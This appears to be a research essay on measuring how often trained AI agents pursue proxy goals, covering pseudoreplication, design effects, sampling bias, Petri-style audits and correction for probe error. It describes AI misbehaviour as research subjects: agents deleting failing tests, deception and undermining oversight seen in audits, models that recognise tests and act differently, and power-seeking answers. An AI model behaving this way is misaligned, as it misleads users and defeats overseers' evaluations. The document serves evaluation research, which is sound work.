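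The same is true of some newer tests of whole agents. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an auditor model plays a malicious user who asks an agent to help cause catastrophic harm. A coding agent that refuses every such request might still delete failing tests for an honest user. ANCHOR was not designed to test for this, so it does not put the agent in a situation that would reveal it.

### Audits of frontier models

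Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, comes closer to a probe. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test over many turns, simulating any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes results for 14 frontier models and 111 seed instructions. The behaviours observed included deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and compared more recent models.

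Other audits cover fewer models or overlap with these. Anthropic and OpenAI ran alignment evaluations on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic said it was interested in their propensity for harmful action. AISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 in simulated work at an AI company. Adding up the lists could count the same model more than once, and a pre-release snapshot may differ from the version that users get. At least 14 frontier models had been through an audit of this general kind by October 2025. Dividing 14 by the Index's 30 would be meaningless because the 30 are products, not models.

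How many of the 14 were tested in distinguishing situations depends on which pairs of goals the scenarios separate. For example, Petri can look for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If a user proudly presents a business plan with an obvious flaw, a model that has learned to help the user will mention the flaw, while a model that has learned to win the user's approval will praise the plan. A researcher could therefore record which of these two goals the model's answer served.

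Petri's judge scores each transcript on dimensions such as how concerning the behaviour was, not on which goal the model pursued. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a version with 173 seed instructions and 38 dimensions, including how funny a model is. It kept 101 of the instructions as relevant to misalignment, and eight of the dimensions as both relevant and useful for distinguishing models. A "concerning" score could come from a proxy goal, from an intended goal pursued by forbidden means, or from plain compliance with a bad request.

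Petri's scores are not frequencies either. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers reported that absolute scores were unstable across the default mix of seed instructions, while comparisons between models remained informative. If one model averages 3 out of 10 and another averages 2 on the same scenarios, the first probably behaves worse, but it does not necessarily misbehave 30% of the time. The scenarios can also be as selective as published cases. In later work with Petri, for example, Anthropic looked for simulated deployments in which an agent's failure would plausibly be harmful.

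Models may also recognise a test and behave well because of it, much like the hypothetical model that Shah and colleagues describe, so Petri 2.0 includes changes to make scenarios more realistic. AISI calls misalignment evaluations "still nascent" and considers them much harder than capability tests, because they have to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, not just what it can do.

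Despite these limits, the audits completely cover a defined group, which most evidence on deployed agents does not. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A list of one developer's releases is short and fairly uncontroversial, so it can serve as a sampling frame, unlike a list of "AI agents". With a fixed set of scenarios, each tied to a named intended goal and a named proxy, the same audits could measure what share of released versions pursue those proxies. That share would apply to models working with tools that an auditor simulates, whereas in actual products the same models work with real tools and whatever permissions the maker or customer has given them.

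## How many independent cases a count contains

A long count may contain few independent cases. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index are built on about eight model families, and similar repetition occurs with every other unit of counting. An agent plays many episodes (single attempts at a level), a training run can save many checkpoints, an environment can host many runs, and a paper can describe several environments. Anyone counting proxy goals has to decide which of these observations add new evidence and what they are evidence about.

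### One maze agent and 102 episodes

Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 episodes. This is a fairly precise measure of how consistently that agent chose the gem, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 94%. But all 102 episodes come from one agent, so they add only one case to a count of agents.

The researchers also state that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds. This is evidence about agents, but they don't give the number of seeds in the text, captions or appendix. The number matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that retraining with a new seed can change an agent's preference. If three out of three agents preferred the gem, the share of seeds that produce such agents could still be as low as 37%. With ten out of ten, the lower limit would be 74%.

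Compute requirements help explain why episodes are the usual unit. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU hours, so training 102 separate agents would have taken about 3,060. Running another 102 episodes with an existing agent takes very little compute. The same paper also plots the values that CoinRun's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, assigns to different scenes, averaged over 950 images. The plot's error bars are narrow because there are many images, and they reflect variation between images, not between training runs.

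### Nesting and pseudoreplication

Observations are nested when each belongs to a group, as each episode belongs to one checkpoint, each checkpoint to one run, and each run to one environment. Members of a group resemble one another because of what they share. All episodes of one checkpoint use the same network weights, and all CoinRun agents trained in the original way saw the coin next to the same kind of wall.

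In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, the ecologist Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term "pseudoreplication" for statistically testing a treatment's effect when the treatment was not replicated or the replicates are not independent. His simplest example involves no treatment, so it closely resembles estimating a base rate. A researcher wants to know how fast maple leaves decompose in a lake at a depth of one metre, and puts eight bags of leaves at one spot. The average loss after a month describes only that spot, and adding more bags there would not show how the rate varies elsewhere at the same depth. Similarly, running more episodes with one trained agent does not show how goals vary across trained agents.

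Another of his examples shows how extra measurements can make a conclusion worse. A researcher sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on the beetles there. Before the spraying, one half happened to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50. With three samples from each half, the chance of wrongly finding an effect is 6%, close to the intended 5%. It rises to 16% with 30 samples and 88% with 300, because extra samples make the original difference between the halves easier to detect. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are.

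A comparison of two training procedures can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains one agent with each procedure and tests each agent on thousands of episodes. The agents will almost certainly differ a little, since even two agents trained with the same procedure would. With enough episodes, that difference becomes statistically significant, and the researcher may mistake an effect of the random seed for an effect of the procedure.

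Two of Hurlbert's subtypes closely match ways of counting agents. Temporal pseudoreplication treats successive measurements of one unit as independent, as a count of checkpoints does. Sacrificial pseudoreplication pools measurements from several units, which discards information on how the units differ. Pooling all episodes from ten agents into one percentage does this, and so does reporting only the average score of several fine-tuned models.

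The mistake is common. Hurlbert surveyed 176 ecological experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. More than thirty years later, in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Of these, 22% clearly replicated the right unit, 46% did not, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

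Lazic and colleagues suggest choosing the unit to count based on what the conclusion is about. To show that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, a researcher needs several strains of each kind, because the hypothesis is about strains. A thousand mice from one strain of each kind would show only that those two strains differ. By the same reasoning, a claim about one agent needs several episodes, a claim about a training procedure needs several runs, and a claim about trained agents in general needs several environments.

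A single unreplicated case can still be informative. Hurlbert accepts that whole lakes and watersheds are hard to replicate, and he praises two large field studies that used no replicates and, with minor exceptions, no statistical tests. In a later reply to a critic, he added that valid tests do exist for certain unreplicated experiments. Frontier models are also hard to replicate. A developer can describe one model's behavior in detail, but should not use the number of test episodes to put a narrow interval around the share of training runs that would go wrong.

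### One ledger, counted six ways

In an invented ledger, researchers trained 120 agents in four environments and classified every agent. Environments A and D appear in the same paper, while B and C each have their own.

| Environment | Runs | Runs with a proxy goal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0% |

To count episodes as well, suppose each agent plays 100 test episodes. Agents with a proxy goal serve it in 90 of them, and the other agents serve that goal by accident in ten. To count checkpoints, suppose the researchers saved ten checkpoints from each run in C, all with the proxy goal, and one checkpoint from every other run.

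| Unit | Proxy cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 3,920 | 12,000 | 32.7% |
| Checkpoints | 79 | 165 | 47.9% |
| Runs | 34 | 120 | 28.3% |
| Environments, average of their rates | – | 4 | 52.5% |
| Environments with any proxy case | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Papers with any proxy case | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The checkpoint figure is the easiest to reject as an estimate of the share of agents with a proxy goal. Saving more checkpoints in C raised the pooled rate from 28.3% to 47.9%, although nobody trained or tested another agent. The episode figure combines the share of agents with a proxy goal and how consistently they act on it. If the same 34 agents had pursued the proxy goal in every episode, the episode figure would have been 35.5%.

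The rate by run depends on how many agents the researchers trained in each environment. Environment A supplies 100 of the 120 runs, so the pooled rate is close to A's. If they had trained 100 agents in C and five in A, and each environment's rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 92%. Averaging the four environments' rates removes this dependence, but it gives five runs in D as much influence as 100 runs in A.

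Counting environments with at least one proxy case is worse in this respect, because the chance of finding one rises with the number of runs. With only five runs, A would have had a 33% chance of showing no proxy goals and being counted with D. D may also produce proxy goals, since the 95% upper limit on its rate is still 45% after five runs without one.

The figure for papers depends on how researchers divide their results among papers. If A and D had appeared in separate papers, the figure would have been 75%. Papers also aren't nested as neatly as the other units, since one paper can cover several environments and several papers can cover the same one. The three papers that each report training a CoinRun agent cover separate runs by separate teams, which is evidence that the result does not depend on one team's work, but they cover only one environment. A paper that reuses another's code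 adds less evidence, because it can inherit the same fault. For example, the picture-shrinking step that often hid the line in the original maze would have affected every group that used that code unchanged.

### The design effect

Language-model evaluations have the same structure, because many tests contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a correction from the social sciences. If $d_{gi}$ is the amount by which the score on question $i$ of group $g$ differs from the average score, and $n$ is the number of questions, then

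$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i<j} d_{gi}\,d_{gj},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error one would calculate if all the questions were independent. The extra term contains a product for every pair of scores in the same group. When two scores in a group tend to be both high or both low, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

With equal groups of $m$ observations, there are $n(m-1)/2$ of these products. On average each equals the variance of the scores times $\rho$, the correlation between two observations from the same group. The formula then reduces to

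$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The factor is 1 when $\rho$ is 0, so every observation counts in full, and it rises to $m$ when $\rho$ is 1, so each group counts as one observation.

Correcting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, which consist of 250 problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 percentage points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 after the correction. The 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard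 error was about three times the uncorrected one.

For proxy goals, the groups are environments and the observations are runs. Four environments with 30 runs each and a $\rho$ of 0.5 have a design effect of $1+29\times0.5=15.5$, so the 120 runs give about as much information as 7.7 independent runs. Adding runs in the same environments barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed $4/0.5=8$. If the 120 runs were spread over 40 environments, with three in each, they would be equivalent to 60 independent runs.

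$\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between environments. A value of 0.5 isn't extreme. In the earlier example, where half of all environments had a 90% rate of proxy goals and the other half 10%, $\rho$ is 0.64. The design effect applies only to claims that extend beyond the environments studied. A researcher estimating the rate in environment A can count all 100 of its runs as independent if the seeds were chosen at random.

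Extra episodes add some information, up to a limit. Miller considers a test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling six reduces it by five-ninths. No number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

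An agent's episodes work similarly. If an agent serves a proxy goal 89% of the time, a researcher who watches one episode has an 11% chance of misclassifying the agent. Taking the majority of nine independent episodes reduces that chance to about 0.1%. After that, almost all the remaining uncertainty about the share of agents comes from having tested few agents, and a hundred more episodes of the same agents would not reduce it.

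### Separating runs from environments

Hurlbert usually advises averaging all the measurements of a unit into one number before doing any statistics. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, do this when they compare learning algorithms on 26 Atari games. They average 100 test episodes into a single score for each run, so the run is their unit. They also point out that fixing the seed may not make training fully repeatable, because some GPU computations vary from one execution to the next. A second run with the same seed may therefore produce a slightly different agent.

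Most research in the field uses only three to ten runs per task, because more would take too much computing. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times to see how much such small samples matter. They estimated that the median score then in general use needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assume are enough. When only a few runs are available, they recommend an interval from a stratified bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws runs at random, with replacement, from those available for each game, recalculates the overall score each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

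This procedure redraws the runs but keeps the games fixed. In the invented ledger, it would give an interval of about 47% to 56% for the average of the four environments. That interval applies only to A, B, C and D, and it is too narrow even for them. Redrawing five proxy cases from C always gives five proxy cases, so the method treats C's rate as exactly 100%, although five proxy cases in five runs are also consistent with a rate of 55%. If the four environments are a sample from a larger population, the usual interval for the mean of four numbers is 52.5% plus or minus 79 percentage points, which covers every possible rate.

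A hierarchical model handles both kinds of variation at once. It first gives every environment $e$ its own rate $p_e$. The number of proxy cases $k_e$ among its $n_e$ runs then varies by chance, as the number of heads does when someone tosses a biased coin. Next, the model treats the rates themselves as draws from a common distribution, whose width represents the variation between environments. A usual choice for rates is

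$$p_e\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad k_e\mid p_e\sim\text{Binomial}(n_e,p_e).$$

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses this beta-binomial form for test accuracy. Its tasks correspond to the ledger's environments, and its questions correspond to the ledger's runs.

The model separates chance variation between runs from differences between environments by comparing the spread of the observed rates with the spread that chance alone would produce. If every environment in the ledger had the pooled rate of 28.3%, the rate observed in five runs would typically differ from it by about 20 percentage points, and the rate observed in 100 runs by about 4.5. The four observed rates have a standard deviation of 50 points, which chance can't plausibly explain, so the model attributes most of it to the environments.

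It also pulls each environment's estimate towards the overall mean, most strongly where there are few runs. Suppose for simplicity that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, which gives a mean rate of 50% and a $\rho$ of 0.5. The best estimate for an environment is then $(k_e+0.5)/(n_e+1)$. D's estimate moves from 0% to 8% and C's from 100% to 92%, while A's hardly moves from 20%. These estimates are more sensible than the raw rates, since five runs are poor evidence for a rate of exactly zero.

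In practice the researcher also has to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and four environments are too few for this. However many runs each environment has, the data contain only four rates from which to judge how widely rates vary. Leaving out D would raise the average from 52.5% to 70%, and leaving out C would lower it to 37%. If the rates were normally distributed and known without error, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four environments, and from 0.80 to 1.34 times with 30. Rates between 0% and 100% do not follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a rough guide.

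The value of $\rho$ is correspondingly uncertain, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. The 120 evenly divided runs would be equivalent to about 31 independent runs if $\rho$ were 0.1 and about four if it were 0.9. A Bayesian analysis can still produce an answer from four environments, but that answer will rely on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much environments vary. Lazic and colleagues warn that a multilevel model can't make up for replicating the wrong thing in an experiment.

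*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to compare methods across datasets, treating results within a dataset as correlated and the datasets' average differences as draws from a population. Applied to proxy goals, this approach would treat environments as a sample from a population. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar model to pool results from separate evaluation settings. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies hierarchical models to repeated tests of one fixed system, where the units are questions or alternative wordings of a prompt. That suits a developer who has already trained the system, but testing it on more questions would not show how a retrained system would behave.

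Reporting rules can make the choice visible. Under the checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the whole run. For the ledger, a researcher would have to either label the interval of 47% to 56% "variation between runs in these four environments" or give an interval that rules out no value and label it "variation between environments".

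## Whether untested agents count as intended

Every interval in that ledger, however wide, described agents that somebody had tested. For most deployed agents, there is no public evidence of testing, so it is unknown whether they have the intended goal or a proxy. A base rate for the whole population therefore depends largely on what one assumes about them.

### Three rates from the same data

Suppose 1,000 separately trained agents are in deployment, and researchers have probed 20 of them and found that four have proxy goals. Assume for now that the probe is never wrong and that every agent has either the intended goal or a proxy goal, so the other 16 probed agents have the intended goal.

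Counting the 980 untested agents as intended gives a rate of 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, while dropping them gives 4 in 20, or 20%. The second rate is 50 times the first, even though both use the same test results.

It is also possible to assume nothing about the untested agents. Economists have a method for this called partial identification, which Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. They report every value that is consistent with the data and with the assumptions they are prepared to defend. Let $\tau$ be the share of agents tested, $\gamma$ the rate of proxy goals among them, and $u$ the unknown rate among the rest. The base rate is

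$$p=\gamma\tau+u(1-\tau)=0.2\times0.02+u\times0.98.$$

Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the base rate is somewhere between 0.4% and 98.4%. The width of that range, 98 percentage points, is the share of agents left untested. A bigger study with the same coverage would not narrow it, because testing 20,000 agents out of a million also leaves 98% untested.

The figure of 0.4% is the bottom of the range because it counts every untested agent as intended. That is the most favourable assumption consistent with the data, although it may look like caution about assigning proxy goals without evidence.

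The wide range shows that 0.4% and 20% both rest on assumptions about the 980 untested agents, but an obvious objection is that it is too wide to be useful. Manski notes that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, later thought the same of its results. Manski responds with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that people have less reason to believe.

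People can also make decisions when they know only a range for the rate. One rule Manski favours is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a safeguard costs \$2 million per agent and prevents a \$20 million loss if the agent has a proxy goal. Buying it for every agent wastes at most \$1.92 million per agent, if the rate is 0.4%. Not buying it costs up to \$17.68 million more per agent than buying it, if the rate is 98.4%, so a developer following the rule would buy it. In a choice like this one, the rule amounts to acting as if the rate were 49.4%, the midpoint of the range. A developer who finds that absurdly pessimistic must be assuming something about the untested agents, and should state the assumption.

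### Who gets tested

Dropping the untested agents is justified if the choice of which agents to test had nothing to do with their goals, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". If the researchers chose their 20 agents at random, the assumption holds by design, and the estimate is 20% with a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%. If they chose the agents some other way, they can calculate the same interval, but it accounts only for chance variation and not for possible bias in the selection.

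Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test, and most of those tested had symptoms or had been near an infected person. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed only that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones. This put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is wide, but without the assumption it would have covered almost every possible rate.

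If researchers chose the 20 most suspicious agents, the same reasoning makes 20% an upper estimate, so the range is 0.4% to 20%. This range doesn't account for sampling error. Because 20 agents is a small sample, the rate among similarly suspicious agents could plausibly be as high as 44%.

The assumption that untested agents have intended goals is harder to defend than the same kind of assumption about patients, because an agent with a proxy goal shows no symptoms in ordinary situations. Testers may also choose agents that are less likely than others to have proxy goals. For example, a company may offer auditors the model that has had the most safety training, and academics may probe well-known models because access is cheap. If tested agents are less likely to have proxy goals, the share of all agents with proxy goals is between 20% and 98.4%.

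Between these cases, one can state how strong the selection might be. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, uses a factor $\kappa$, which is the odds of being tested for an infected person divided by the odds for an uninfected one. Applied to agents, with a probe that makes no mistakes, the formula is

$$p=\frac{\gamma\,[1+(\kappa-1)\,\tau\,(1-\gamma)]}{\kappa(1-\gamma)+\gamma}.$$

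| Odds of being probed for an agent with a proxy goal, relative to one without | Base rate implied by 4 in 20 |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 98.4% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| Half | 33% |
| Equal | 20% |
| Double | 11% |
| Five times | 5% |
| Unlimited | 0.4% |

A researcher who believes that the odds were between equal and five times as high can report a range of 5% to 20%. The 0.4% in the last row is correct only if the testers, who examined 2% of the agents, picked out every agent that had a proxy goal.

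### What a clean record is worth

A better argument for treating the 980 untested agents as intended is that people use them every day. A probe covers only the situations its designers thought of. Wide use brings up many others, including some in which an agent pursuing a proxy would behave differently from one pursuing the intended goal. Users can complain that an agent deleted the failing tests instead of fixing the program, even if they know nothing about proxy goals. A long record without such complaints is therefore evidence that the agents aren't pursuing proxies, including ones nobody has identified.

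Aviation relies on records of this kind. As *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains, an aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification but may eventually make tens of millions of flights. But certification initially requires confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in those months, that supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. A developer could widen access to an agent in the same gradual way.

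The strength of this evidence depends on two quantities. Let $b$ be the share of uses that are distinguishing situations, and $d$ the chance that somebody notices and reports the failure when one occurs. If an agent has the proxy goal, the chance that $n$ uses produce no report is

$$(1-bd)^n.$$

An agent with the intended goal produces no such reports. For someone who starts out thinking a proxy goal is as likely as not, the probability after a clean record is

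$$\Pr(\text{proxy}\mid\text{no reports})=\frac{(1-bd)^n}{1+(1-bd)^n}.$$

A clean record can be very weak or almost conclusive evidence against a proxy goal, depending on how much the agent has been used. Suppose one use in a thousand is distinguishing and users report one failure in a thousand, so that $bd$ is one in a million. After 100,000 clean uses, the probability of a proxy goal has fallen only from 50% to about 47.5%. After a million it is 27%, and after 10 million it is about 0.005%.

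In the invented population, suppose the 20 probed agents were a random sample, so each untested agent starts with a 20% chance of having a proxy goal. Thirty of the untested agents are popular and have 10 million clean uses each, while the other 950 have 100,000 each. These records make a proxy goal very unlikely in the 30 popular agents. For each of the others, the chance falls only to 18.4%, and the estimate for the whole population falls from 20% to about 18%. The 30 popular agents account for about three-quarters of the untested agents' use, but the goals of the other 950 remain unknown.

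These calculations assume that an agent with the proxy goal acts on it in every distinguishing situation, that nobody changes the agent during the period, and that uses are independent, each with the same chance of producing a report. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that the 10 million uses come from 100 companies with 100,000 uses each, and that the distinguishing situation can arise in only 1% of companies' set-ups, where it leads to a report once in 10,000 uses. The average chance of a report is still one in a million per use. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 companies has such a set-up, so if there are no reports, the probability of a proxy goal is about 27%, compared with 0.005% under the simple formula.

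Engineers have studied this problem in software that must not fail. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) looked at the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to complete extensive testing without failing. This can happen if all the test inputs were easy, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

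*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work on safety-critical software that fails during testing and is then fixed. That work shows that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting successes again from zero. By that standard, a developer who patches an agent after a complaint should not present it as having a clean record since the patch.

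The chance of a report, $d$, may also be lowest for some of the proxies that matter most. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose designers wanted it to write useful code, but which learned to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its changes. If a reviewer accepts a change that looks right but is not, the assistant has achieved its goal because nobody noticed the failure.

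When $b$ is zero, the record provides no evidence. The formula gives 1 for any number of uses, so a 50% prior stays at 50% even after a billion uses. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she prefers. Years of satisfied use would not have shown which goal it had learned, but once the pandemic began, almost every request would have been a distinguishing situation.

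In practice nobody knows $b$, which limits what even an enormous record can show. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a proxy goal and, if it does, a 50% chance that no distinguishing situation has yet arisen. Then the probability of a proxy goal can't fall below one third, however many clean uses follow. The record may still be good evidence that the agent will cause few complaints next month in similar conditions, which is all the aviation argument requires.

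### When a passed probe misleads

The 16 agents that passed the probe may not have the intended goal either, because a sensible test can miss a proxy. Gopher, the language model that asked what 6 was, is an example. Sums with one or three unknowns were new to it, but a tester who tried only those would have concluded that it had learned the right goal. On such sums, a model that asks only for what it needs behaves just like one that always asks something first. Gopher went wrong only when there were no unknowns, even though its prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. A test can therefore be off-distribution and still fail to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

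Language models may also recognize that they are in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that AISI made on two Anthropic models. When AISI asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 brought it up unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Someone who looked only for unprompted remarks would have thought that recognition was becoming rarer.

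It is difficult to detect when a model recognizes an evaluation without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, while leaving any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. They then tested whether any of three kinds of method for reading a model's internal activations could predict the sign before it appeared. None did so reliably, although this model relied on conspicuous cues and should have been an easy case.

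Models do seem to carry information about whether they are being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read the activations of six models could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six. Its best score for each model was above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't establish that the models act on the difference, and results are mixed in the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review. Some found that changing a model's awareness of a test shifted its behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models, while another found at most small effects. For now, a passed probe is weaker evidence if the model could have recognized it as a test, but how much weaker is unknown.

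A model that treats every test as real may still fail too rarely for a small test to catch it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, try to predict such failures before they occur. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a bad output, which may be small but not zero even if every output so far was fine. They then take the ten highest probabilities and project how high the worst one would be in a much larger set of queries. If $p_n$ is the probability exceeded by only one query in $n$, they assume that for large $n$

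$$-\ln(-\ln p_n)\approx A+B\ln n,$$

so that a straight line fitted to the ten worst test queries can be extended to larger values of $n$.

Experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Another experiment used 100,000 generated system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

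The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. For proxy goals, this difference is usually the whole difficulty. For example, a set of sums with one, two or three unknowns, however large, is not a sample of sums with no unknowns. The method is more promising for a developer who can draw test queries from real use, and who could then use near-failures to estimate how common failures are before anyone reports one.

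### Correcting for probe errors

If a probe's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the chance that the probe flags an agent that has a proxy goal. Specificity, $Sp$, is the chance that it clears an agent that has the intended goal. The share of agents that it flags, $q$, combines correct detections and false alarms:

$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

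$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Suppose a probe flags 10% of agents, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate of proxy goals is then $0.08/0.48$, or about 16.7%. In a group of 1,000 agents, about 167 would have a proxy goal. The probe would flag 100 agents, about 83 correctly and about 17 wrongly. Of the 900 that pass, about 83 would also have a proxy goal, so an agent that passes still has a 9.3% chance of having one, compared with 16.7% before the test.

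A sensitivity of 50% is plausible. If a probe would catch 90% of agents with a proxy goal, but 45% of those agents recognize the probe and behave as their designers intended, its sensitivity drops to about 50%.

With the same error rates, the estimate of 4 in 20 from the invented population rises to 37.5%, and its interval of 6% to 44% becomes roughly 8% to 87%. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles both the estimate and the width of the interval. The upper estimate for a sample of suspicious agents also rises from 20% to 37.5%.

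The error rates are also uncertain, which widens the interval further. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. This is largely because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. When a condition is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can account for every positive result. The formula can also give a negative rate, in which case the assumed error rates can't be right for that sample.

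Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured in one group must also hold in the group to which they are applied. To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need agents already known to have proxy goals. They can train some on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun, but a probe that detects these may do worse on agents whose proxy goals arose by accident.

Unlike a direct assumption about what share of the agents that pass have a proxy goal, an assumption about the test's sensitivity doesn't build in a conclusion about how common proxy goals are. Manski and Molinari made the equivalent of the direct assumption for COVID-19, assuming that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative result were infected. Stoye points out that their upper limit on the infection rate could then never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative.

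The correction fails for a proxy that nobody has thought of. The probe may be no more likely to flag an agent with that goal than an agent without it. In that case $Se$ equals $1-Sp$, the correction's denominator is zero, and the results contain no information about how common the goal is.

### What a random audit would require

A random audit would remove the doubt about who gets tested. In *From case counts to probability sampling*, Siems and Münnich (2026) compared reported case counts with random samples by simulating a year of an epidemic in a digital copy of two German districts. The case counts were reliable only while infection was very rare. Once it passed about 3% to 5%, they mostly reflected who was getting tested. Random samples did not have this bias, but they had to be impractically large when infection was rare.

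The same would be true of agents. If ten of the 1,000 agents had a proxy goal, a random audit of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Common goals are easier to measure. To estimate a rate of about 20% to within five percentage points in a large population, auditors would need to test around 250 agents with a perfect probe. With a probe that has 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity, they would need to test around 680, even if they knew those error rates exactly.

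The auditors would first need a complete list of deployed agents to sample from. No such list exists, so developers would have to register each version they release and the products that use it. The auditors would then choose versions at random, before anyone had seen a result.

Researchers who sample agents would need access to every agent they draw. Suppose they draw 100 agents, the developers of 30 refuse, and 14 of the other 70 have a proxy goal. The rate among the tested agents is 20%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. In one HIV survey, 19 of 244 women declined the test, and Edwards and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to tested women who resembled those who declined in age, education and other recorded traits. This adjustment works if the recorded traits explain the refusals, but a developer may refuse because it suspects that its agent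 has a proxy goal, which no list of traits would capture.

Auditors would need to test the released model with the tools and permissions that customers give it, because these can create distinguishing situations that don't arise when a copy is tested in a laboratory without them. They would also need enough sessions to measure how consistently the model behaves, tests that are hard to tell from ordinary work, and information about how the developer trained the model, since proxies come from features that never varied in training.

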